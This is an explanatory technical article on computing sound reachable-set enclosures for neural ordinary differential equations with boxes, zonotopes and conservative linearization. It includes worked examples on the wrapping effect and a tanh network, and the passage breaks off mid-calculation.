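# Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes for verifying neural ordinary differential equations

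## What does it mean to verify a neural ODE?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a trained neural network. Its input is the starting state of the equation and its output is the state reached some time later, whereas an ordinary network passes its input through a finite stack of layers. Verifying a neural ODE means proving that every starting state in a given set leads to acceptable behaviour. Simulating each starting state is impossible because there are infinitely many, so verification tools compute a region guaranteed to contain every resulting state and check that the whole region is acceptable. Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes are two families of shapes used for these regions. Both can represent a rotated box exactly, while the simplest shape, an axis-aligned box, must grow to contain it.

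### The model and its two uses

In symbols, a neural ODE is $x'(t) = f(x(t))$ with $x(0) = u$, where the state $x$ is a vector of $n$ numbers and $f$ is the network. A small but typical instance has two layers:

$$x' = W_2 \tanh(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ and the vector $b_1$ turn the state into a list of hidden values, tanh squashes each value to between −1 and 1, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ turn the results into $n$ rates of change. Once training has fixed the matrices and vectors, the only unknown is the initial state.

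Neural ODEs date from 2018. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) allows any number of layers in $f$ but assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that two outputs never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. The two-layer form always satisfies this because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the product of the norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$ works as the multiple. Lipschitz continuity guarantees that each starting state has exactly one trajectory, which exists for all time, and that different trajectories never meet.

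Few practical classifiers consist of a neural ODE alone. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore define a general neural ODE (GNODE) as a chain of layers in which at least one is a neural ODE and the others may be ordinary network layers. An image classifier might compress the picture with convolutional layers, run a neural ODE on the compressed vector and finish with a layer that produces one score per class. A neural network that controls a machine also fits the definition if a neural ODE models the machine and the feedback loop is unrolled into a chain, with a copy of the controller and machine for each control step. A verifier computes the output set of each layer and uses it as the input set of the next, so any excess in one set is passed on to later layers.

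People use neural ODEs either as layers in a larger network or as models of a process, and the use determines what to verify. A neural ODE layer replaces a run of similar layers. The designer fixes its final time before training, typically at 1, and only the state at that time passes to the next layer. The intermediate states have no meaning for the user. A neural ODE that models a process describes something that unfolds in time, such as a cart balancing a pole. The user picks the time horizon, and the state at every moment up to it matters. A cart that hits a wall at time 0.4 is unsafe even if the model puts it back in the middle of the track at time 1.

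### Reachable sets and what a tool can conclude from them

Write $\Phi(t,u)$ for the state at time $t$ of the trajectory that starts at $u$, and $X_0$ for the set of starting states. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, a paper on a verification tool of that name, give the two definitions that the rest of the subject needs. The reachable set at time $t$ holds all the states the system can occupy at that moment:

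$$R(t) = \{\Phi(t,u) : u \in X_0\}$$

The reachable tube is the union of the reachable sets $R(t)$ over all times from 0 to the final time $t_f$. Verifying a neural ODE that serves as a layer requires only the reachable set at $t_f$, but verifying one that models a process requires the whole tube.

An over-approximation, or enclosure, is a computed set $\Omega$ that contains the reachable set and usually more. A method is sound if its enclosures always contain every reachable state. The enclosure may still contain points that no trajectory visits, which is why Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call their method sound and incomplete.

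The most common property to check is that the system avoids an unsafe region. The tool tests whether the enclosure intersects that region. For example, in a case study on adaptive cruise control, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues enclosed the distance between two cars over time and showed that the enclosure stayed above the minimum safe distance.

For a classifier, the property is usually that a bounded perturbation of the input doesn't change the label. Take an image $z$ and let $X_0$ contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of $z$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The classifier is robust at $z$ if it gives all of these images the same label. Since the label is the class with the highest score, robustness also means that the outputs avoid a region, here the one where another class scores at least as high as the correct one. Let $y$ be the correct class and $x_j$ the score of class $j$.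 The tool must show that $x_y - x_j > 0$ throughout the enclosure for every $j \neq y$.

A sound enclosure contains every real trajectory, so if it doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the tool has proved that no trajectory enters that region. If it does overlap, the tool returns "unknown", because the enclosure alone can't show whether a real trajectory enters the region or the overlap lies entirely in the excess, the part of the enclosure that no trajectory reaches. A very loose enclosure is still sound, but it leads to "unknown" for nearly every question, so the method is useful only if the excess is small enough.

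Some tools add a verdict that comes from elsewhere. TNODEV returns SAFE, UNKNOWN or FALSIFIED, and it obtains the last of these by simulation. Before it computes any enclosure, it simulates the corners of the starting set, the centre and some random points. If one of these runs ends in a violation, that run is a counterexample and the question is closed. (The tool's specifications concern the state at the final time only, so they do not cover a process that must stay safe throughout.)

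A million safe runs do not prove that a neural ODE is safe, because an untested starting state might still lead to a violation. In high dimension, even the corners of the set of starting states are too many to test. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and the set of its perturbed versions has $2^{784}$ corners, roughly $10^{236}$.

One could try to fill the gaps between samples with a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. That does give a proof, but only because each sample now stands for a small region, which amounts to computing an enclosure after all. The price is steep. Zhang (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, analyses an algorithm that cuts the starting box into pieces and encloses the end states of each. The bound on the number of pieces is proportional to

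$$\left(\frac{2\,w\,e^{\mu H}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}$$

where $w$ is the width of the starting box, $H$ the time horizon, $\varepsilon$ the tolerated excess and $\mu$ a bound on the rate of separation. The dimension $n$ sits in the exponent. What is affordable for two state variables may be hopeless for twenty.

Even a single simulated run is inexact, because ordinary solvers return approximate values. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) points out that the error estimates that sometimes accompany these values carry no guarantee. Validated solvers also bound the truncation and rounding errors. *Validated solutions of initial value problems for ordinary differential equations* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Corliss) states that when such a solver returns a result, it guarantees that the problem has a unique solution and that the result encloses it. That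 guarantee applies to the exact flow of the equation, whereas a deployed model computes its output with an ordinary solver.

### Why not compute the reachable set exactly?

For a linear system $x' = Ax$, one can compute the set of states reachable at time $t$ exactly, apart from rounding error. The solution starting from $u$ is $\Phi(t,u) = e^{At}u$, so the matrix $e^{At}$ maps the whole starting set to the reachable set at time $t$. If the starting set is a box, the reachable set is a parallelepiped, a slanted box with straight edges.

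When the equation contains a tanh, the solution map $\Phi$ normally has no closed form, and it bends straight edges into curves that a short list of numbers cannot describe. Sayed and colleagues state that the reachable set of a neural ODE cannot be computed exactly. However, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, Zhang's algorithm covers the set of end states with finitely many boxes whose union sticks out by at most $\varepsilon$ in any coordinate, provided that every starting state has a solution up to the final time. The two-layer network always meets that condition. In principle, then, the set can be approximated as closely as desired, and the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

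### Boxes and the arithmetic of intervals

The least computationally demanding enclosure is a box, which has one interval for each coordinate and so takes $2n$ numbers to describe. Interval arithmetic evaluates a formula on boxes one operation at a time. The sum of $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ is $[a+c,\,b+d]$, and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Moore built the first validated solvers on this arithmetic in the 1960s.

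Interval arithmetic overestimates in two ways. One is the dependency problem, which arises because the arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same variable as if they could take different values. Neher and colleagues give the example of $x/(1+x)$ for $x$ between 1 and 2. The true range is $[1/2,\,2/3]$, but interval arithmetic divides $[1,2]$ by $[2,3]$ to get $[1/3,\,1]$. Variables repeat often in neural networks because every hidden unit takes the same state as input. For example, if two hidden units both compute $\tanh(x)$ and the output layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but for $x$ between −1 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range of approximately $[-1.52,\,1.52]$.

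A box also cannot record that two coordinates rise and fall together, which is a problem when the property compares coordinates. Suppose the score of the right class lies in $[2.1,\,2.9]$ and that of a rival lies in $[1.0,\,2.3]$. The box includes points where the rival wins by up to 0.2. If the two scores always rise and fall together, the right class may be ahead at every reachable point, but a tool that uses only the box must still return "unknown".

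### The wrapping effect

The other source of excess is geometric, and it would remain even if every individual range were exact. A validated solver moves forward in short steps. After each step, it encloses the current set in a shape it can store and uses that shape as the starting set for the next step. The solver then propagates any extra points in the shape as if they were reachable. The resulting growth is called the wrapping effect. *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher, 2016) traces it to an observation by Moore in 1965.

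Moore's example is a rotation:

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = -x$$

Every trajectory circles the origin and returns to its starting point after time $2\pi$. A square of starting states therefore rotates without changing size and returns exactly to where it began. The dynamics have no uncertainty and no nonlinear terms to approximate.

Now enclose it with boxes. When a square of side $s$ turns through an angle $\theta$, one of its edges extends $s|\cos\theta|$ in the horizontal direction and the adjacent edge $s|\sin\theta|$. The smallest upright box around the turned square therefore has side

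$$s\,(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|)$$

Rotating a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an axis-aligned box multiplies the side length by $\sqrt{2}$. If each new box is then rotated and enclosed in the same way, eight turns complete a full revolution and multiply the side length by $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$. In Zhang's version, the square has side 0.1 and the final box has side 1.6, so the box has 256 times the area of the set it encloses.

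One might hope that smaller steps would help, as they do against most numerical errors. Here they do harm. With $m$ equal turns per revolution each turn is $\theta = 2\pi/m$, and for small angles $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ is close to $1 + \theta$. The growth over one revolution is then about

$$\left(1 + \frac{2\pi}{m}\right)^{m}$$

which tends to $e^{2\pi}$, about 535, as $m$ grows. The exact factors climb towards that limit:

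| Turns per revolution | Angle of each turn | Factor per turn | Growth of the side over one revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.307 | 72 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.176 | 178 |
| 64 | 5.625° | 1.093 | 300 |
| limit | towards 0° | towards 1 | 535 |

Quarter-turn steps are harmless only because a square rotated by 90 degrees lines up with the axes again. In the limit of small steps, each revolution multiplies the side by about 535, so after two revolutions it is about 287,000 times its original length. A solver for a nonlinear equation can't avoid this growth by taking large steps, because its bounds on the truncation error hold only over short ones.

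Neural ODEs can easily have rotating dynamics. Near zero, tanh is almost the identity, so a two-layer tanh network with zero offsets behaves near the origin like the linear system with matrix $W_2 W_1$, and training can make that matrix a rotation. The benchmarks of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues include spirals and a damped oscillator, both of which turn as they evolve.

The remedy is to store the set's orientation along with its size. Zhang ran the same rotation twice, each time with a cover tolerance of 0.02. When the propagation step re-boxed the set as it went, the algorithm had to cut the starting square ever more finely to hold that tolerance, and the number of boxes rose over time. The algorithm needed only 85 boxes, both at the start and at each of the eight later times up to a full revolution, when the step kept a rotating internal frame instead.

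A parallelepiped that turns with the flow helps in the same way, and Nedialkov and colleagues note that it works well for pure rotations. It works less well when the flow also shears the set, because the parallelepiped's edges drift towards a common direction and it must then grow much larger to enclose the small errors from each step. A parallelepiped has only as many edge directions as the state has dimensions, but a zonotope can have more.

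## What is a zonotope, and how does it follow a linear system?

A zonotope consists of a centre point and a list of vectors, its generators, along which the set extends in both directions. For a centre $c$ and generators $g_1, \dots, g_p$, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define it as

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \Big\}$$

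Each factor $\alpha_i$ varies independently. Storing the set in $n$ dimensions takes $n(p+1)$ numbers, and the set's order is $p/n$.

The zonotope with centre $(1,1)$ and generators $g_1 = (1,0)$, $g_2 = (0,1)$ and $g_3 = (1,1)$ is a hexagon, which can be built one generator at a time. The first generator stretches the centre into a horizontal segment from $(0,1)$ to $(2,1)$. Sliding that segment up and down by $g_2$ sweeps out the square with opposite corners $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$. Sliding the square both ways along the diagonal by $g_3$ gives the hexagon with corners $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(3,1)$, $(3,3)$, $(1,3)$ and $(-1,1)$. Each pair of opposite edges is parallel to one of the generators, and each edge is twice as long as that generator.

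A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis, and a parallelepiped is one with $n$ generators in independent directions. Listing the generators can be a short description even of a set with a huge number of corners. For example, the set of perturbed MNIST images has $2^{784}$ corners but only 784 generators. Flipping the sign of every factor reflects a point through the centre, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A triangle lacks this symmetry, so it is not a zonotope.

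To find the largest value of coordinate $j$, set each factor to $+1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of its generator's $j$-th entry. The bounding box in that coordinate is thus

$$c_j \pm \sum_{i=1}^{p} |g_{i,j}|$$

which gives $1 \pm 2$ in both coordinates of the hexagon. The same reasoning works in any direction $\ell$, where the largest value of $\ell \cdot x$ is $\ell \cdot c + \sum_i |\ell \cdot g_i|$.

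We can use this formula to resolve the classifier example that we could not decide with a box, where the right class scores between 2.1 and 2.9 and a rival scores between 1.0 and 2.3. If the two scores rise and fall together, a zonotope with centre $(2.5,\,1.65)$ and the single generator $(0.4,\,0.65)$ describes them. The right class leads by 0.85 at the centre, and the generator changes this lead by at most $|0.4 - 0.65| = 0.25$, so the right class always leads by at least 0.6.

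### Which operations are exact?

Collect the generators as the columns of a matrix $G$ and write the zonotope as $(c \mid G)$. Following a linear system takes two operations, a linear map and a Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of one point from each of two sets. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff give the formulas:

$$M Z = (Mc \mid MG), \qquad Z_1 \oplus Z_2 = (c_1 + c_2 \mid [\,G_1 \; G_2\,])$$

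Both operations are exact. Multiplying $c + \sum \alpha_i g_i$ by $M$ gives $Mc + \sum \alpha_i M g_i$, with the same factors over the same range. The sum of two zonotopes is a zonotope with the generators of both.

Both operations require little computation. With $n$ generators in $n$ dimensions, a linear map is one matrix product, which takes on the order of $n^3$ multiplications for a square matrix, and a Minkowski sum takes only the $n$ additions for the centres. For polytopes stored as lists of linear inequalities, Althoff, Frehse and Girard put the Minkowski sum at on the order of $2^n$ operations. With other simple shapes, one of the two operations can produce a different kind of shape. An axis-aligned box is generally no longer axis-aligned after a rotation, and the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid.

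Intersections, unions and convex hulls of zonotopes are usually not zonotopes. Cutting one corner off a square leaves a pentagon, which has no centre of symmetry, and neither does the convex hull of a square and a distant point. The union of two separate squares is not convex. A tool must enclose these results in a larger zonotope or switch to another kind of set. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations between the factors, represent intersections exactly but require more computation. Verification often doesn't require the full intersection. To check whether a zonotope touches an unsafe region bounded by one linear inequality, the tool only has to evaluate the formula for the largest value in one direction.

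The exact volume is also hard to compute in high dimensions. It equals $2^n$ times the sum of $|\det|$ over every choice of $n$ of the $p$ generators. The hexagon has three such determinants, each with absolute value 1, so its area is $4 \times 3 = 12$. A zonotope with 50 generators in ten dimensions requires about ten billion determinants.

### A rotating square, in numbers

If a system $x' = Ax$ starts from the zonotope $(c \mid G)$, its reachable set at time $t$ is exactly the zonotope $(e^{At}c \mid e^{At}G)$, because the matrix exponential $e^{At}$ is a linear map. The number of generators does not change.

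Take the rotation $x' = y$, $y' = -x$, which made boxes grow by a factor of 16 in one revolution. Its matrix exponential is

$$e^{At} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t & \sin t \\ -\sin t & \cos t \end{pmatrix}$$

Start from a square with centre $(1,0)$ and generators $(0.1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.1)$, so its side is 0.2 and its area 0.04. After a step of 45 degrees, every cosine and sine in the matrix is 0.7071 in size, and the result is

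| | Start | After 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (1, 0) | (0.7071, −0.7071) |
| First generator | (0.1, 0) | (0.0707, −0.0707) |
| Second generator | (0, 0.1) | (0.0707, 0.0707) |
| Area of the zonotope | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Area of its bounding box | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The zonotope is exactly the turned square. Its bounding box has twice the area, but the tool computes that box only to report a range or check a property, and it starts the next step from the two rotated generators. After eight steps, or one full revolution, the centre and both generators are back where they began, apart from rounding. The same is true however many steps a revolution takes.

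A sound tool must also account for the infinite series that defines the matrix exponential, $e^{Ar} = I + Ar + (Ar)^2/2! + \dots$. Althoff, in *Build Your Own Reachability Analyzer with CORA*, a tutorial for the MATLAB toolbox CORA, keeps the terms up to power $l$ and bounds each entry of the rest by

$$\frac{(\|A\| r)^{l+1}}{(l+1)!} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\|A\| r}{l+2} < 1$$

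For the rotation with a step of $r = 0.1$ and terms up to the fourth power, the bound is below $10^{-7}$. The tool adds this uncertainty to the matrix, so the computed set is very slightly larger than the exact one.

### Covering the time between two points

A neural ODE that models a process must also be safe between the time points. The standard zonotope algorithm for $x' = Ax + u$, which Antoine Girard published in 2005, therefore computes one zonotope for each time interval. It proceeds as follows:

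1. Compute $\Phi = e^{Ar}$, the matrix that advances every state by one step of length $r$.
2. Enclose all states between time 0 and time $r$, using the starting set, its image under $\Phi$ and a margin for the curvature of the trajectories.
3. Add a set that covers everything the input $u$ can contribute during a step.
4. Multiply the result by $\Phi$ and add the input's contribution again, once for each remaining interval.

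The second step takes the most work. Suppose first that there is no input. A trajectory from $x$ to $\Phi x$ stays close to the straight segment between them, and a point on that segment has the form

$$\frac{I+\Phi}{2}\,x + \lambda\,\frac{I-\Phi}{2}\,x, \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Substituting $x = c + \sum \alpha_i g_i$ produces a new centre $\frac{I+\Phi}{2}c$, the $p$ generators $\frac{I+\Phi}{2}g_i$, one generator $\frac{I-\Phi}{2}c$ scaled by $\lambda$, and $p$ terms $\lambda\alpha_i \frac{I-\Phi}{2}g_i$. The products $\lambda\alpha_i$ also lie between −1 and 1, so Girard's method replaces each product with a new independent factor. This is sound, but it discards the products' dependence on $\lambda$ and $\alpha_i$, which adds to the over-approximation. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems*, a 2021 paper that applies the same construction to systems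 whose matrix changes with time, reports $2p+1$ generators for the result.

The zonotope now covers the straight segments, but the trajectories themselves are curved. Althoff's tutorial bounds the gap by subtracting the straight path from the true one. At time $t$ the difference is

$$\Big[\,e^{At} - I - \frac{t}{r}\big(e^{Ar} - I\big)\Big]\,x(0)$$

When both exponentials are expanded, the constant and linear terms cancel. The largest remaining term for small steps is $\frac{1}{2}A^2(t^2 - tr)$, where $t^2 - tr$ lies between $-r^2/4$ and 0. For the rotation, $A^2 = -I$, so the trajectory bulges outwards by at most about $r^2/8$ times its distance from the origin, which is the height of a circular arc above its chord. For $r = 0.1$ and distance 1, this height is about 0.00125. The tutorial bounds the higher terms in the same way and adds the resulting set to the zonotope.

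Girard's original margin is simpler and looser. It extends the set in every direction by

$$\alpha = \big(e^{r\|A\|} - 1 - r\|A\|\big)\,\max_{x \in X_0}\|x\|$$

which is about 0.0052 in the same example, roughly four times the actual height of the arc. A short implementation of the algorithm appears in JuliaReach's *A Reachability Algorithm Using Zonotopes*, part of the documentation for a reachability toolbox in the Julia language. Anyone who copies the code should correct one line: it divides by the size of the starting set where the formula multiplies. Doubling every starting state doubles the gap between curve and segment, so a bound that shrinks as the states grow cannot be sound. The slip makes little difference in the examples on that page because their largest starting state is close to 1.

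For the rotating square, smaller steps tighten the enclosure between time points, whereas they made the repeated boxes worse. The square never reaches beyond 1.105 in the first coordinate. With a 45-degree step, the zonotope for the first interval, including the tutorial's curvature term, extends to about 1.26. With $r = 0.1$, a step of just under 6 degrees, it extends to about 1.11. The excess from the first interval doesn't compound, because without input the zonotope for each later interval is an exact linear image of the one before.

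*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) proves that an enclosure of this kind converges to the exact reachable set as the step shrinks to zero. It shows separately that the excess from the curvature margin, from the zonotope around the straight segments and from the allowance for time-varying inputs vanishes. *Conservative Time Discretization* (Forets and Schilling, 2021) reviews other ways of covering the first interval. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Luo, Kochdumper and Bak, 2024) notes that the usual methods are accurate only for small steps. In one of its examples, a single polynomial zonotope covers a linear system's whole 5-second time horizon.

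### Inputs and repetition

In $x' = Ax + u$, the input $u(t)$ may be a known constant, or it may vary freely within a set $U$. The second case matters for nonlinear neural ODEs because $U$ can hold the error of a linear approximation. Linearity lets the tool compute the effect of the starting state and the effect of the input separately and then add them. If the size of $u$ never exceeds $\mu$, the input can move the state during one step by at most

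$$\beta = \frac{e^{r\|A\|} - 1}{\|A\|}\,\mu$$

Girard's algorithm adds a box of this radius at every step. The CORA tutorial instead multiplies $U$ by the terms of the matrix series, which preserves more of the shape of $U$. For example, an input confined to a line produces a thin set rather than a full box.

In one of JuliaReach's examples, the system spirals inwards in the plane, with $\|A\| = 5$, inputs up to 0.05 and a step of 0.02. The box added at each step has a radius of only about 0.001, but it adds two generators every time. The zonotope for the first interval has seven generators, five for the straight segments and two for the margins. By the 100th interval it has $7 + 99 \times 2 = 205$ generators, an order above 100 for a state with two coordinates. Since each step multiplies the whole list by $\Phi$, the total work grows with the square of the number of steps.

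A tool can cap the list by order reduction, replacing the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators, but this reintroduces the wrapping effect. For linear systems with a constant matrix there is a better way. Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, presented an algorithm that avoids the problem by reordering the calculation. Let $Z_0$ be the enclosure of the first interval and $V_0$ the input's contribution during one step. The algorithm updates three sets:

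$$Z_k = \Phi Z_{k-1}, \qquad V_k = \Phi V_{k-1}, \qquad Y_k = Y_{k-1} \oplus V_{k-1}$$

where $Y_0$ contains only the origin. The enclosure for interval $k$ is $Z_k \oplus Y_k$, the same set as before. But the matrix now multiplies only $Z_{k-1}$ and $V_{k-1}$, whose generator counts never grow. In the JuliaReach example that means nine generators per step instead of up to 203. The accumulated set $Y_k$ only receives additions, so no order reduction is necessary. The shortcut depends on every step using the same matrix and the same set of inputs, which a nonlinear system generally does not offer.

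These methods could handle fairly large linear systems early on. In *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss computed zonotope enclosures for systems with up to 100 state variables within a few seconds, even though the entries of $A$ were uncertain. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017) reports that zonotopes and related methods could by then handle several hundred state variables.

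### A neural ODE without activation functions

Removing the tanh from the two-layer neural ODE leaves

$$x' = W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{W_2 W_1}_{A}\,x + \underbrace{W_2 b_1 + b_2}_{u}$$

This is a linear system with a constant input. More layers without activation functions would only add matrices to the product. The width of the hidden layer no longer matters once the tool has multiplied the matrices. With two state variables and 50 hidden units, $W_1$ and $W_2$ have 200 weights in total, but $A$ has only four entries.

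Because $u$ is a single known vector, it adds no generators. The state at time $t$ is

$$x(t) = e^{At}x(0) + \int_0^t e^{As}u\,ds$$

and the integral is the same for every starting state, so it merely shifts the centre. The reachable set at any chosen time is therefore a zonotope with as many generators as the starting set, exact apart from rounding and the tiny remainder of the series. If the block serves as a layer with final time 1, it computes $e^A x(0)$ plus a fixed vector, which an ordinary fully connected layer without an activation function could do as well. Image classifiers whose ODE blocks are linear are correspondingly easy to verify.

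Manzanas Lopez and colleagues treat linear neural ODEs separately for this reason. Their tool, NNVODE, uses star sets for linear blocks and zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes only for nonlinear ones. A star set is a centre plus a combination of vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case where the only constraint is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. The image of either kind of set under a linear map can be computed exactly.

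Distinguishing linear from nonlinear models saved time in the 2022 experiments. On a two-dimensional spiral with a time horizon of 10 seconds, NNVODE took 7 to 8 seconds for the linear model and 46 to 47 for the nonlinear one. The gap was far wider in the cruise-control study, where the same controller was paired with two learned models of the cars' motion. NNVODE verified the linear model in 0.86 seconds but needed 998.7 for the nonlinear one.

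## How is a zonotope carried through nonlinear dynamics?

With the tanh back in the network, no single matrix maps the starting set to the reachable set, and the exact image of a zonotope is generally curved, so no zonotope can match it. Over a short time step, though, the states stay in a small region where the network is close to linear. Conservative linearization therefore replaces the dynamics with a linear system plus a bounded error set that covers the difference between the two. The methods for $x' = Ax + u$ then apply, with the error treated as the input $u$.

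Althoff, Stursberg and Buss published the zonotope version in 2008 in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. Their method computes a new linear model around the current set at every time step. Some earlier methods instead divided the state space into a fixed grid with one linear model per cell, but a grid with $w$ segments per coordinate has $w^n$ cells in $n$ dimensions. The 2008 method also bounds the error separately in each coordinate. An earlier method by Han and Krogh applied the largest error in any coordinate to all of them, so a coordinate with an error of 0.001 could be given a bound of 0.1 because another coordinate had an error that large.

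### One step of the algorithm

The version in Althoff's CORA tutorial advances the set from time 0 to time $r$ as follows:

1. Choose an expansion point $x^*$ near the middle of the states expected during the step.
2. Compute $f(x^*)$ and the Jacobian $A$, the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $x^*$. The dynamics become $x' = f(x^*) + A(x - x^*) + e$, where $e$ is the error of the linear model.
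3. Ignore $e$ and propagate the starting zonotope through the linear system, both to time $r$ and over the interval in between.
4. Guess a box $\bar{L}$ that might contain every value of $e$.
5. Let $e$ vary freely within $\bar{L}$ and add its effect to the linear result. This gives the tube under the guess.
6. Bound the error over that tube by a box $L$.
7. If $L$ fits inside $\bar{L}$, accept it. Otherwise enlarge the guess and return to step 5.
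8. Compute the set at time $r$ with $L$ as the error set, and start the next time step from it.

The guess is necessary because the tube and the error depend on each other. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) takes the first guess from the previous time step, where the error was probably similar. In its benchmarks, which use a second-order version of the algorithm, one to three rounds were enough. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) enlarges a failed guess by a fixed factor around its centre.

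The error box adds at least one generator per coordinate at every time step. Since $A$ also changes from step to step, the tool needs order reduction, which it could avoid with a constant matrix.

### The Lagrange remainder

Step 6 requires a bound on the difference between $f$ and its linear model. Taylor's theorem gives this difference exactly. For coordinate $i$ it is

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - x^*)^T H_i(\xi)\,(x - x^*)$$

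where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f_i$ and $\xi$ is some point on the straight segment between $x^*$ and $x$. This expression is the Lagrange remainder. The theorem does not give the position of $\xi$, but a zonotope is convex, so if it contains both $x^*$ and $x$ it also contains $\xi$. A bound on $H_i$ over the whole tube therefore covers every possibility.

Suppose the tube is a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_1, \dots, g_p$. No state in it is further from $x^*$, coordinate by coordinate, than

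$$\gamma = |c - x^*| + \sum_{k=1}^{p} |g_k|$$

Althoff and colleagues combine this distance with the largest absolute value of each second derivative:

$$|e_i| \le \hat{L}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma^T \max|H_i|\,\gamma$$

The bound is smallest when $x^*$ is the centre of the tube, because the term $|c - x^*|$ is then zero. The tool must choose $x^*$ before it computes the tube, so the paper estimates the centre by moving half a time step ahead from the centre $\hat{c}$ of the starting set, to $\hat{c} + \frac{r}{2}f(\hat{c})$.

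*Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024) still uses this bound, in a controller that plans ahead under uncertainty. In *Accurate reachability analysis of uncertain nonlinear systems*, Rungger and Zamani also start from a first-order approximation but add the Minkowski sum of two convex sets to the linear term.

### The derivatives of a tanh network

For the two-layer network $f(x) = W_2\tanh(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, write $h = W_1x + b_1$ for the inputs of the hidden units. The slope of tanh is $1 - \tanh^2$, so the chain rule gives the Jacobian

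$$A = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(1 - \tanh^2(h_k)\big)\,W_1$$

evaluated at $x^*$. This is the product $W_2W_1$ of the linear case with a factor between 0 and 1 for each hidden unit. A unit with an input near zero passes changes through almost in full, while one with a large input hardly responds.

Differentiating again gives the entries of $H_i$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_l} = \sum_k (W_2)_{ik}\,\tanh''(h_k)\,(W_1)_{kj}\,(W_1)_{kl}, \qquad \tanh''(h) = -2\tanh(h)\big(1 - \tanh^2(h)\big)$$

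The function $\tanh''$ is zero at the origin, reaches its largest magnitude of about 0.770 at $h \approx \pm 0.658$, and approaches zero as $|h|$ grows further. A fixed combination of the network's weights therefore bounds each of its second derivatives, however large the set becomes.

The tool uses interval arithmetic to bound these formulas over the tube. It encloses the tube in a box and computes an interval for each $h_k$ from the corresponding row of $W_1$. It then finds the range of $\tanh''$ on each interval, multiplies that range by the weights, and sums the results over all hidden units.

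Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of $\tanh''(h) = -2\tanh(h)\,(1 - \tanh^2(h))$. If $h$ lies between 0.4 and 0.65, then $\tanh(h)$ lies in $[0.380,\,0.572]$ and $1 - \tanh^2(h)$ in $[0.673,\,0.856]$. Because of the dependency problem, multiplying these intervals gives a bound of 0.98 on $|\tanh''|$, although the true maximum is 0.77. A tool can obtain the exact range by evaluating $\tanh''$ at both ends of the interval and at any of its extrema, $h = \pm 0.658$, that the interval contains.

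The box around the tube causes another loss. Take a hidden unit that computes $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$ and a set with the single generator $(0.1,\,0.1)$. The two coordinates rise and fall together, so $x_1 - x_2$ is constant and the remainder is zero. The formula for $\hat{L}_i$ uses only the half-widths $\gamma = (0.1,\,0.1)$ and gives up to 0.015. For this kind of network one can do better by writing the remainder as

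$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}\,\tanh''\big(h_k(\xi)\big)\,\big(w_k \cdot (x - x^*)\big)^2$$

where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W_1$. The largest value of $w_k \cdot (x - x^*)$ over a zonotope follows directly from its generators, and in the example it is zero.

### A worked step

Consider a single state variable with

$$x' = f(x) = -x + 2\tanh(x), \qquad x(0) \in [0.4,\,0.6]$$

The term $-x$ is linear, so it adds −1 to the first derivative and nothing to the second. With a time step of 0.1 and expansion point 0.5, the values are $f(0.5) = 0.4242$ and $f'(0.5) = 1 - 2\tanh^2(0.5) = 0.5729$. The linear model with its error is

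$$x' = 0.4242 + 0.5729\,(x - 0.5) + e$$

Solving it over one step gives

$$x(0.1) - 0.5 = 1.0590\,\big(x(0) - 0.5\big) + 0.0437 + (\text{effect of } e)$$

and if $|e|$ never exceeds $\ell$, its effect is at most $0.1029\,\ell$. The starting zonotope has centre 0.5 and generator 0.1. Without the error, it becomes a zonotope with centre 0.5437 and generator 0.1059, which is the interval $[0.4378,\,0.6496]$.

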